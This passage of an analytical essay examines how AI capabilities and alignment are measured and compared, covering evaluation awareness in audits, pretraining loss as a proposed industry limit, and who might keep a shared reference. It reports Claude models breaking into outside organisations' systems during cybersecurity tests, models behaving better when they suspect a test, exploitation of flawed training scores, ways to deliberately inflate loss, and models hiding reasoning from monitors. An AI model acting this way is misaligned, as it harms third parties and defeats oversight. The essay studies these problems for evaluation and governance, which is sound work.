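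Safeguards provide a cleaner case because the two models are known to have equal ability. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter filters against misuse. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blogger's reading of Anthropic's results table, paddo (2026) notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on TerminalBench. The filters had stopped it on tasks unrelated to hacking.

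Evaluators had met the problem earlier with Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, reports that flagged requests never reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. An evaluator using the API got a refusal and had to decide whether to count it as a failure or retry on Opus 4.8. Both choices are defensible. The lower score is right for a customer, who gets the filters along with Fable, but not for someone who wants to know what the weights could do if stolen.

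### The audit scores of December 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discusses how AI companies could limit the pace of development. His evidence includes automated alignment audits, in which AI models put another model through staged situations and grade its conduct. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The scores appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

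| Model | Audit score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The four models are in order of size, and all went through the later stages of training in the same batch. Kaplan takes the trend as a sign that a more capable base model learns more from alignment training. He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2, the model that behaved best, also showed the most awareness of being evaluated.

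We can work out how much this could matter. Suppose awareness shapes a choice in a share $w$ of the transcripts, and lowers the score by $d$ in those. If $u$ is the score the model would get without any awareness, the reported score is

$$Y = u - wd$$

and so $u = Y + wd$. For $w$ we can borrow the figures that cheema collected, 0.36 for Opus 5.5 and 0.43 for Mythos 5.2, which, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. They may not describe exactly the audits that Kaplan used, so the results below are only illustrations.

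| Assumed effect of awareness, $d$ | Opus 5.5 without it | Fable 5.2 without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.79 | 2.67 |
| 1 point for both | 3.15 | 3.10 |
| 2 points for both | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| None for Opus, 1 point for Fable | 2.79 | 3.10 |

An awareness effect would have to be large, about 1.7 points, to cancel Fable's lead if it affected both models equally, but 0.3 points would be enough if it affected only Fable. An effect of one point in both models would leave the order intact but raise both scores almost to Haiku's reported 3.19, which might itself need correcting.

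Anthropic's published figures do not show which row is closest to the truth. cheema's main complaint is that the company reports how often awareness shapes a choice but gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of its effect on behaviour. $d$ could be negative if models sometimes behave worse when they suspect a test. The trend across the four models is also hard to attribute to a single cause, because a larger model is likely to be better both at learning good conduct and at spotting a test.

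### From a ranking to a threshold

Even if awareness had no effect and Fable 5.2 really were the best behaved of the four, we still wouldn't know whether it was safe enough to run a hospital's computers, just as knowing which aircraft is highest doesn't establish whether it will clear a hill.

Claude Mythos 5 showed that the two questions can have very different answers. In the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release, Anthropic described its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, better than that of nearly all earlier Claude models, and better aligned than that of other developers' models. AISI then gave the model a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that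 affected real people and organisations.

AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the filters against hacking were off, so 9 in 43 is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in an office. The result also doesn't contradict the system card, because Mythos 5 could have been better than almost every alternative and still have done this.

An absolute threshold has to begin with a harm and a frequency that someone has decided to tolerate. Say the limit is one serious incident in 10,000 sessions. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent sessions is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below the limit, an evaluator needs enough clean sessions to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

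$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A limit of one incident in 10,000 sessions requires about 30,000 test sessions without an incident. If awareness of the test shaped the model's choices in 43 per cent of them, only the other 57 per cent would be evidence of how it behaves when it isn't reacting to the test, and the evaluator would need about 53,000 sessions. The sessions must also resemble real use. A million customer service tests would not show how often the model causes incidents when it has access to a bank's payment system.

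Truong and colleagues leave safety evaluation out of their programme for a related reason. The right response to a request can depend on context and values, unlike the correct answer to a sum.

No one can count incidents for rare catastrophes, so developers construct an argument instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known faults is low, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what remains. The alignment assessment is only one of four supports for the claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The others are experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and the way these models were trained. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more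 common than it believes.

Such an argument can change independently of any ranking. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to a worse score than the previous model's.

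Outsiders can't easily check a verdict of "low", and a threshold offers little protection if someone sets it after seeing the score. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed the argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next system card, makes a similar complaint about the card's section on biological weapons. The numbers rise with each model and the company judges that they are not yet high enough, but Mowshowitz wants to know what number would have been.

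### Making the test harder to recognise, or less important

Evaluators can make tests more like real work. OpenAI has built evaluations from real use of its products, and Longterm Wiki, an unsigned reference site, reports that models' awareness of being tested was "far lower" in them than in ordinary tests before release. Realism should reduce the error for all models, but a strong model may notice unrealistic details that a weaker one misses, so the remaining error may still differ between them.

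A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Evaluation invariance, which cheema defines as consistent behaviour whether or not a model believes it is in an evaluation, would have helped. A more realistic test would not have prevented the break-ins. Anthropic asks for this consistency in the document that sets out Claude's intended character, calling it prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real".

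Monitoring models in deployment avoids the need to simulate real conditions. OpenAI searched samples of its production traffic for reasoning about graders and oversight, and confirmed it in far fewer than one case in a thousand. This suggests that such reasoning is rare, at least where models write it down. But a model can also react to monitoring. OpenAI warns that if a model behaves well because it believes it is being watched, it may stop when it thinks nobody is looking.

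Searching old records is a related check, and it shows how much an evaluator can overlook. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. That search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million records, mostly from testing and training. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This method finds harm only after it has happened, but it can provide the counts needed for an absolute threshold.

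The remaining option is to measure awareness and its effect, much as a test engineer records the temperature and corrects for it. An evaluator can compare a model's behaviour in transcripts with and without signs of awareness, but the two groups may differ in other ways, since an outlandish scenario is both easier to recognise as a test and more tempting to misbehave in. Changing the model's awareness directly gives better evidence. Longterm Wiki summarises an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it less suspicious. Stated awareness of being tested fell from about 80 per cent to between 0 and 40 per cent, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to between 1 and 9 per cent.

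Here the original score of zero was too favourable, and the experiment gives some idea of how much. The same measurement on Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 would supply the missing values of $d$. The correction would be rougher than the one for a hot runway, because altering a model's internal activity may change more than its awareness of being tested. Researchers would also have to repeat the work for every new model.

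## A live case: pretraining loss as a shared yardstick

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly over pretraining loss, a yardstick that needs no test questions. Pretraining loss is a language model's average error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning (RL). Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In RL, it attempts tasks such as science problems and software repairs, and the training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score.

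Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that companies should adopt this loss as a common measure and use it to inform shared safety standards. As a first step, he published OpenAI's own losses. Kaplan responded on 4 December, in the article that discussed the alignment audits, by publishing Anthropic's losses and raising three objections to using loss as a limit.

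### Loss, perplexity and compression

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". To score the last word, an evaluator shows the model the first three and records how much probability it gave to "chocolate" coming next. The evaluator repeats this for every token in the text, converts each probability to its negative natural logarithm, and averages those values. For $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_i$, the loss is

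$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.05, "like" 0.4 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative logarithms are 3.00, 0.92 and 2.30, and the loss $L$ is their average, 2.07. Loss is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits. Perplexity is $e^L$, here about 7.9, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about eight equally likely words each time. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. OpenAI's charts label $L$ as log-perplexity.

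Prediction is also a form of compression. Claude Shannon showed that a program that gives a token probability $p$ can store it in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. The three words above would take about 9 bits, whereas an ordinary text file uses 8 bits for every letter. Pachocki argues from this equivalence that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data, so he sees progress in compression as the main source of surprising new abilities.

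### The proposed limits

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that companies may not be testing for them.

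This is one of his reasons for preferring loss to benchmarks, which can only detect abilities that somebody thought to test. 机器之心 lists others: loss sums up broad capability in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and can be measured before RL, which may bring its own risks.

Measuring loss also avoids most of the choices that make test scores hard to compare. It requires no grader or scaffold, and a larger token budget makes no difference because a model's written reasoning doesn't reduce its perplexity. Evaluators still have to agree on the text, its format, and how much preceding text the model can read.

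*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He left the industry to settle the figure for the first limit.

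Loss is directly connected to that kind of monitoring. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower pretraining loss can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. A limit on how low loss can go would therefore also restrain this ability, which makes models harder to supervise.

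### Different text and different units

Kaplan's charts, as 机器之心 reports them, show Anthropic's pretraining loss falling from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that Claude 1 is a far better predictor than anything OpenAI has built, and that Anthropic crossed a limit of 0.70 more than three years before anyone proposed it.

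The companies' loss values can't be compared directly, because each company measured its models on its own private code and in its own units. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare only the shapes of the curves, not their heights.

The difference comes partly from how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte text (a byte is roughly one letter of English or one character of code).

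| | Tokens | Loss per token (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 250 | 1.00 | 250 | 0.361 |
| Second model | 200 | 1.20 | 240 | 0.346 |

The second model has the higher loss per token, but it predicts the text better. Its tokens are longer, so it has more to get right each time and fewer predictions to make. Dividing the total by the length of the text removes the effect of token size. For a text of $B$ bytes,

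$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N L}{B\ln 2}$$

where $\ln 2$ converts nats to bits.

According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. He says several OpenAI staff quickly replied that this was easy to adjust for. A difference in units can produce a gap as wide as the published one. If OpenAI's tokens held 3.2 bytes of code on average, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 per token would be 0.238 per byte, almost the same number as Fable 5.2's 0.237.

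Token size may also distort OpenAI's own curve. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The uncorrected losses, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, suggest almost no progress. But if GPT-4o's tokens held 5 per cent more text, its loss in GPT-4's units would be about 0.861.

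Bits per byte still doesn't correct for differences in the text. One company's code may be full of predictable standard phrases, while another's may contain arbitrary names that no model could guess. We can't even compare percentage falls in loss, because part of the loss on each company's text may be unavoidable.

Some features of the curves could be the same for both texts. If the losses on the two texts are related by a straight line, $L' = aL + b$, as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are, then every slope on the $L'$ curve is $a$ times the corresponding slope on the $L$ curve. Both curves would then show progress speeding up at the same time and by the same factor.

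### How sharply progress sped up

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, estimated that factor from OpenAI's figures. It fitted two straight lines to the losses of released models, all measured on the same held-out OpenAI code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times.

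A rough calculation for Anthropic gives a much smaller factor, about two. Its loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by about 0.043 a year from then to the unreleased November model. This is based on only three points and an assumed straight-line relation between the two texts, but the bend in OpenAI's curve looks sharper.

The bend may reflect a backlog of improvements rather than a permanent speedup in research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. As evidence, gw cites Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's leaders, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the leading explanation.

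The choice of text could also have exaggerated the bend. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, objected that OpenAI had measured loss on code, and that recent models have been trained with more emphasis on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov offers some evidence against this concern. He measured the losses of 19 downloadable models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, and his main result changed little with the choice of text. But he did not test OpenAI's models or the code OpenAI used. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small.

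The interpretation affects how soon a limit would be reached. At the recent rate, going from the 0.732 loss of OpenAI's unreleased model to 0.70 would take about two and a half months of further progress, and reaching 0.68 would take about four months. At the earlier rate, it would take about one and a half years to reach 0.70 and two and a half years to reach 0.68.

### The gains that loss misses

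Kaplan's most serious objection is that loss cannot measure improvements from RL. He compares loss with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic combines its own benchmarks with external ones. The figures below come from 机器之心's account of the charts. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

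| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

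GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower index score.

Loss does not convert into capability at a stable rate. Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002, or 11 points per 0.001. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rose 27.4 points while the loss fell by 0.141, or about 0.2 points per 0.001. 机器之心 adds that, in METR's analysis, the public capability index showed no acceleration to match the acceleration in loss.

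The index scores aren't fully comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one. Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore be partly due to the scaffold or the token budget. The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores. Fable 5 scores 169.9 on Anthropic's index and 162.5 on Epoch AI's public one. But Kaplan's objection rests on comparisons between models from the same company, and the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large to dismiss as a small difference in configuration.

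The objection rules out a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the question is how much a limit on loss would contribute. Ivanov's study gives a rough answer. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the public index from its pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models. Other improvements, mainly in later training, were therefore enough for about 52 per cent of the usual pace, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75.

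If the same holds at the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does. His models cover only 18 months, during which their developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, developers would probably put more effort into RL, and scores at a fixed loss might rise faster than they did in his data.

### Making a loss look worse

Developers usually have a reason to make test results look better than they should, but a limit on pretraining loss gives them a reason to make the loss look worse. Kaplan argues that they could do this at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss.

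Even a crude method could raise a model's loss. A developer could end pretraining by teaching the model to put 5 per cent of its probability on meaningless tokens at every step. The probability of every real token would then be 0.95 times what it was, and the loss would rise by $-\ln 0.95$, or 0.051. OpenAI's unreleased model would go from 0.732 to 0.783, which is worse than GPT-6.2 Astra and equivalent to losing about four months of progress at the recent rate. Yet the model would still rank the real tokens in the same order, and a little further training could undo the change. Ivanov gives an extreme example, in which a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

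An auditor would notice anything so blatant. Kaplan's examples are subtler because each could be an ordinary engineering choice. A developer could change how the training steps shrink towards the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or switch to a method such as text diffusion, which doesn't train the model on next-token loss. It could also let the format of the evaluation text drift from that of the training data. Lowering its score on a capability index is harder, since the developer would have to make its product worse or lie about the results.

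Davidmanheim considers pretraining loss harder to game than most plausible measures, though he agrees that deliberately sabotaging it on a particular dataset would be fairly trivial. No one has measured how far a developer could raise the loss without harming the finished model. Until someone does, a reported loss above the limit is weak evidence that the model is really on the safe side of it.

### Where the effort would go

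Kaplan's remaining objection is that he expects companies under a limit to take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and apply much heavier RL, perhaps even moving some next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring in one of them is flawed, heavy training can teach the model to exploit the flaw, and the habit may spread. Kaplan links some recent incidents to faulty environments.

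Kaplan also argues that a better pretrained model learns more from alignment training, citing as preliminary evidence the audit scores that fell with model size. draganover's evidence points the other way, since a model with a lower loss can do more without written reasoning. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI found the same pattern. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked, which could also make monitoring less reliable. He responds that AI monitors will improve with pretraining too. Neither company has published a comparison of the two dangers at equal capability, which would show whether a model with modest pretraining and heavy RL is harder to control than one with the opposite mix.

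A limit also wouldn't stop research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites Kaplan's point that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. They might then make a sudden jump when the limit was lifted.

Even so, loss has an advantage over total computation, the yardstick now used in law. California and New York define a frontier model partly by whether its developer used more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used fewer. Kaplan explains that better algorithms have made total computation a much poorer guide to capability than pretraining loss.

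### What a shared text would solve

The companies could make the heights of their curves comparable by measuring loss on the same text and reporting it in bits per byte. Ivanov's study shows that this is practical for downloadable models. He used nine datasets, all written after his models' training data ended, and adjusted the losses for token size. The measurement is easy to repeat, because a developer that has kept an old pretrained model can run it on a new text without rebuilding a scaffold or finding a grader.

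A shared text can still favor the company whose training data it resembles. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They decided that loss on a fixed dataset could not fairly compare models trained on different data, because a model does better on text similar to its own training data, so they used the average of ten easy benchmarks and accepted noisier results. They found that better data had made training about 12 times as efficient over the period, and better methods 3.7 times. Differences in data are therefore a large part of what distinguishes models.

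Ivanov found that losses on his three mixtures of text were strongly correlated, which suggests that a broad mixture would reduce this problem. Correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker. The order of two models close to a limit could easily reverse if the text changed.

A frozen text would also leak into training data. If GPT-6.2 Astra had memorised 5 per cent of the text perfectly and its loss on the rest stayed the same, its overall loss would fall from 0.761 to 0.723, below that of OpenAI's stronger unreleased model. Contamination makes a model look more capable, so a company advertising its progress might welcome it, but a company trying to keep its model's loss above a limit would want to avoid it.

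These problems narrow the choice of who could hold the text. Publishing it would let anyone check the results but would speed up contamination. Using OpenAI's private code would favour OpenAI's models, which have probably seen similar code, and would require OpenAI to show the code to a competitor. A neutral institution could write or collect fresh text for each round and keep it secret until every company had reported. But customers normally have access only to the finished assistant, not the pretrained model, so the institution would have to send the text to the companies or run the test on their computers, perhaps through the outside evaluators both companies have agreed to admit.

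Testing on fresh text reduces contamination, but losses on different texts aren't directly comparable. Companies could link each new text to the last by running the same old pretrained models on both, as long as the old models don't predict one kind of writing unusually well compared with newer models.

A shared text would not reveal gains from RL, prevent a company from raising its loss on purpose, or show where to set the limit. In a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The window from 0.70 to 0.68 is an extrapolation from OpenAI's models on OpenAI's code, and someone would have to recalculate it for any other text.

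Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and combining it with other measures. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these as overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring overall capability would cover gains that loss misses, but companies would have to agree on benchmarks, scaffolds and token budgets to make their scores comparable.

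## Who would keep the reference, and the alternatives to one

If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a text, a set of benchmarks and a token budget, someone would still have to publish the agreement, correct its mistakes and decide when to replace it. The standard atmosphere has needed very little of this work.

### How the atmosphere stayed the same

The World Meteorological Organization publishes the same values as ICAO and ISO up to 32 km. If one of the three changed a figure on its own, anyone could find the change by comparing the tables.

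Revisions have mostly added height. ICAO's profile reached 20 km in 1952 and 80 km in 1993. ISO based its 1975 values up to 50 km on existing ICAO and American profiles. From 50 to 80 km it used newer research, labelled the result an "interim" atmosphere and sent those tables to its members separately. Of the countries that approved the standard, all but Brazil, Japan and Portugal also approved the interim tables. Engineers could therefore tell which layers were settled and which might change.

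The lower layers have changed once. The sea-level temperature was 288.16 K in ICAO's 1952 edition and is now 288.15 K because metrologists revised the kelvin scale. The Celsius value has stayed at 15 °C.

An aircraft maker also has little to gain from a false air density at 5,000 m, because its competitors would use the same figure.

An AI reference could have some of these advantages. Several institutes could publish identical lists of test conditions, or hold identical copies of a model's weights. A keeper could extend a scale upwards by adding harder items without changing the difficulties of the old ones, as Wang and colleagues did with their item bank. But a company whose model does badly on a proposed new version has a reason to oppose it, and a company that keeps its own scale can change it without asking anyone.

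Anthropic's internal capability index shows how easily a private scale can change. For Claude Opus 4.8, the company used 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used for earlier launches. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a statistician's blog post, notes that the values for the older models all shifted slightly and infers that Anthropic recalculated them on the smaller set. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to make the new model look better, but anyone who had fitted a trend to the old values had to fit it again.

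### Possible keepers

No existing body has all four things that the keeper of the reference would need: independence from the AI companies, access to their models, the skill to run difficult tests, and enough authority that others accept its versions of the reference.

| Possible keeper | Independence | Access to models | Technical capacity | Power to set versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Public body, under growing White House influence | Voluntary agreements | Experienced, but small | Over its own tests |
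| International Network | Ten members, none in sole control | Through its members | Varies by member | By consensus |
| MLCommons | Industry consortium | By arrangement with developers | Already runs AI benchmarks | Over its own benchmarks |
| ISO and IEC | National bodies vote | None | Write standards, don't run tests | Widely accepted, but slow |
| EU AI Office | Public body, part of the European Commission | Legal powers | Partly relies on outside help | Within EU law |
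| National metrology institutes | Government-backed, outside the industry | None of their own | Strong on uncertainty, short of AI staff | Well established for physical units |

CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), formerly CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and has the most relevant experience in the United States, but its position has become precarious. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November, cites two former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

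CAISSI had been moving towards the White House for some time. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would work there under Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier.

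Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Neither story gives an example of officials changing a result, and both rely heavily on unnamed sources. But the centre has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The halt in publishing alone would disqualify it as sole keeper, since laboratories can't use an unpublished reference.

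National metrology institutes might be safer keepers of the reference. In *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) argues that they can work across competing companies without a commercial interest, and could provide standard datasets and a central, independent place to test AI systems. NPL is arguing for its own sector, but it acknowledges that metrologists' thoroughness makes them slow, that they can't match the large companies' money or staff, and that routine checking of AI products probably falls outside their remit. Being part of a metrology institute is also evidently not enough to keep politics away, since NPL's list of independent institutes includes NIST, CAISI's parent.

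ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), would suit a reference that rarely changes. ISO circulated its draft atmosphere in April 1972 and published the standard in May 1975. The usual token budget on FrontierMath rose tenfold in 2025 alone, so a budget fixed by a committee working at ISO's speed would be out of date long before it was published. A format for reporting results would stay useful for longer.

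The EU AI Office has the strongest claim to access. Under the AI Act, it can in some circumstances evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. Outside organizations, including METR, give it technical assistance. But its authority stops at the EU's borders, and companies elsewhere may treat its versions of the reference as foreign regulation.

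The International Network comes closest to the arrangement that protects the standard atmosphere. If several of its institutes held the same reference, the others could continue even if one government silenced its own. This would work well for a public document, but each extra copy of secret test items would increase the risk of a leak, so two or three holders might be better than ten.

### What the White House accord requires

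The most prominent recent agreement among AI companies leaves measurement almost entirely to them. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

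Mascellino mentions no common test, metric or reporting format. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's own controls work. Two companies could therefore satisfy every layer and still publish scores that nobody can compare. One could monitor hacking skill with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and the other with 50 million, and an auditor could approve both.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so a shared reference could come out of those meetings. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. According to the Associated Press, the administration hasn't said how it will check that the companies carry it out.

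### One evaluator for every model

A customer choosing between two released models can usually do without a shared reference, although the case for one also relied on there being no simpler alternative. One independent tester can run both models with the same items, grader and budget, without involving either company's engineers or needing the companies to agree on anything. The tester's scaffold may still suit one model better than the other.

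This is harder to do for models that only their developers can run. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that it is possible with the companies' consent. In a pilot, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks, looking at the risk of AI agents used inside the companies acting against their developers' wishes. Assessing them together avoids comparing one company's spring model with another's autumn model. But each company has to agree to take part, and one that expects a bad result could decline the next round.

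Cost is another limit. A test with 100 tasks, ten attempts at each and 10 million tokens per attempt uses 10 billion tokens per model. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, that is $50,000, and running nine such tests on ten models would cost $4.5 million, nearly half of CAISI's annual budget. An evaluator can accept free tokens from developers, as METR does, but it then depends on the companies it is testing.

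Relying on one evaluator also means relying on the range of its tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours and was near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. When METR adds those tasks, it will face the linking problem again, with nobody else's results to check against. A single evaluator's own tasks and settings still serve as a reference, though the companies don't have to negotiate it.

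### Laboratories testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published what they found. Such an exchange can reveal something that neither company's own results show.

In the earlier example, model X scored 70 per cent at laboratory A and model Y scored 74 per cent at laboratory B. Suppose that X is A's own model and Y is B's, and that each laboratory now tests the other's model as well.

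| | Model X (made by A) | Model Y (made by B) | X minus Y in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's test | 70% | 62% | 0.36 |
| B's test | 66% | 74% | −0.38 |

Each model beats the other when its own laboratory runs the evaluation. If this home advantage is about the same size at both laboratories, it is worth about 0.37 and the models are almost exactly equal, but they aren't equal if only one laboratory has the advantage. This comparison needed no reference system. The table can't show where the advantage comes from. Each laboratory may have built a scaffold that suits its own model, trained that model on tasks like those in its evaluation, or put less effort into testing its competitor's.

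If companies tested one another's models, the number of tests would grow quickly with the number of companies. Five companies would have to run 20 tests, whereas a single outside evaluator would run five. Unreleased models are a bigger obstacle, because a company would have to let its competitors use them before release. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that private sharing of evidence between companies "has been tried and it's very difficult in practice", for legal and social reasons. Companies mostly learn about one another's safety work from publications, which Cotra says usually lack the detail needed to copy the work.

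### Evaluators inside the company

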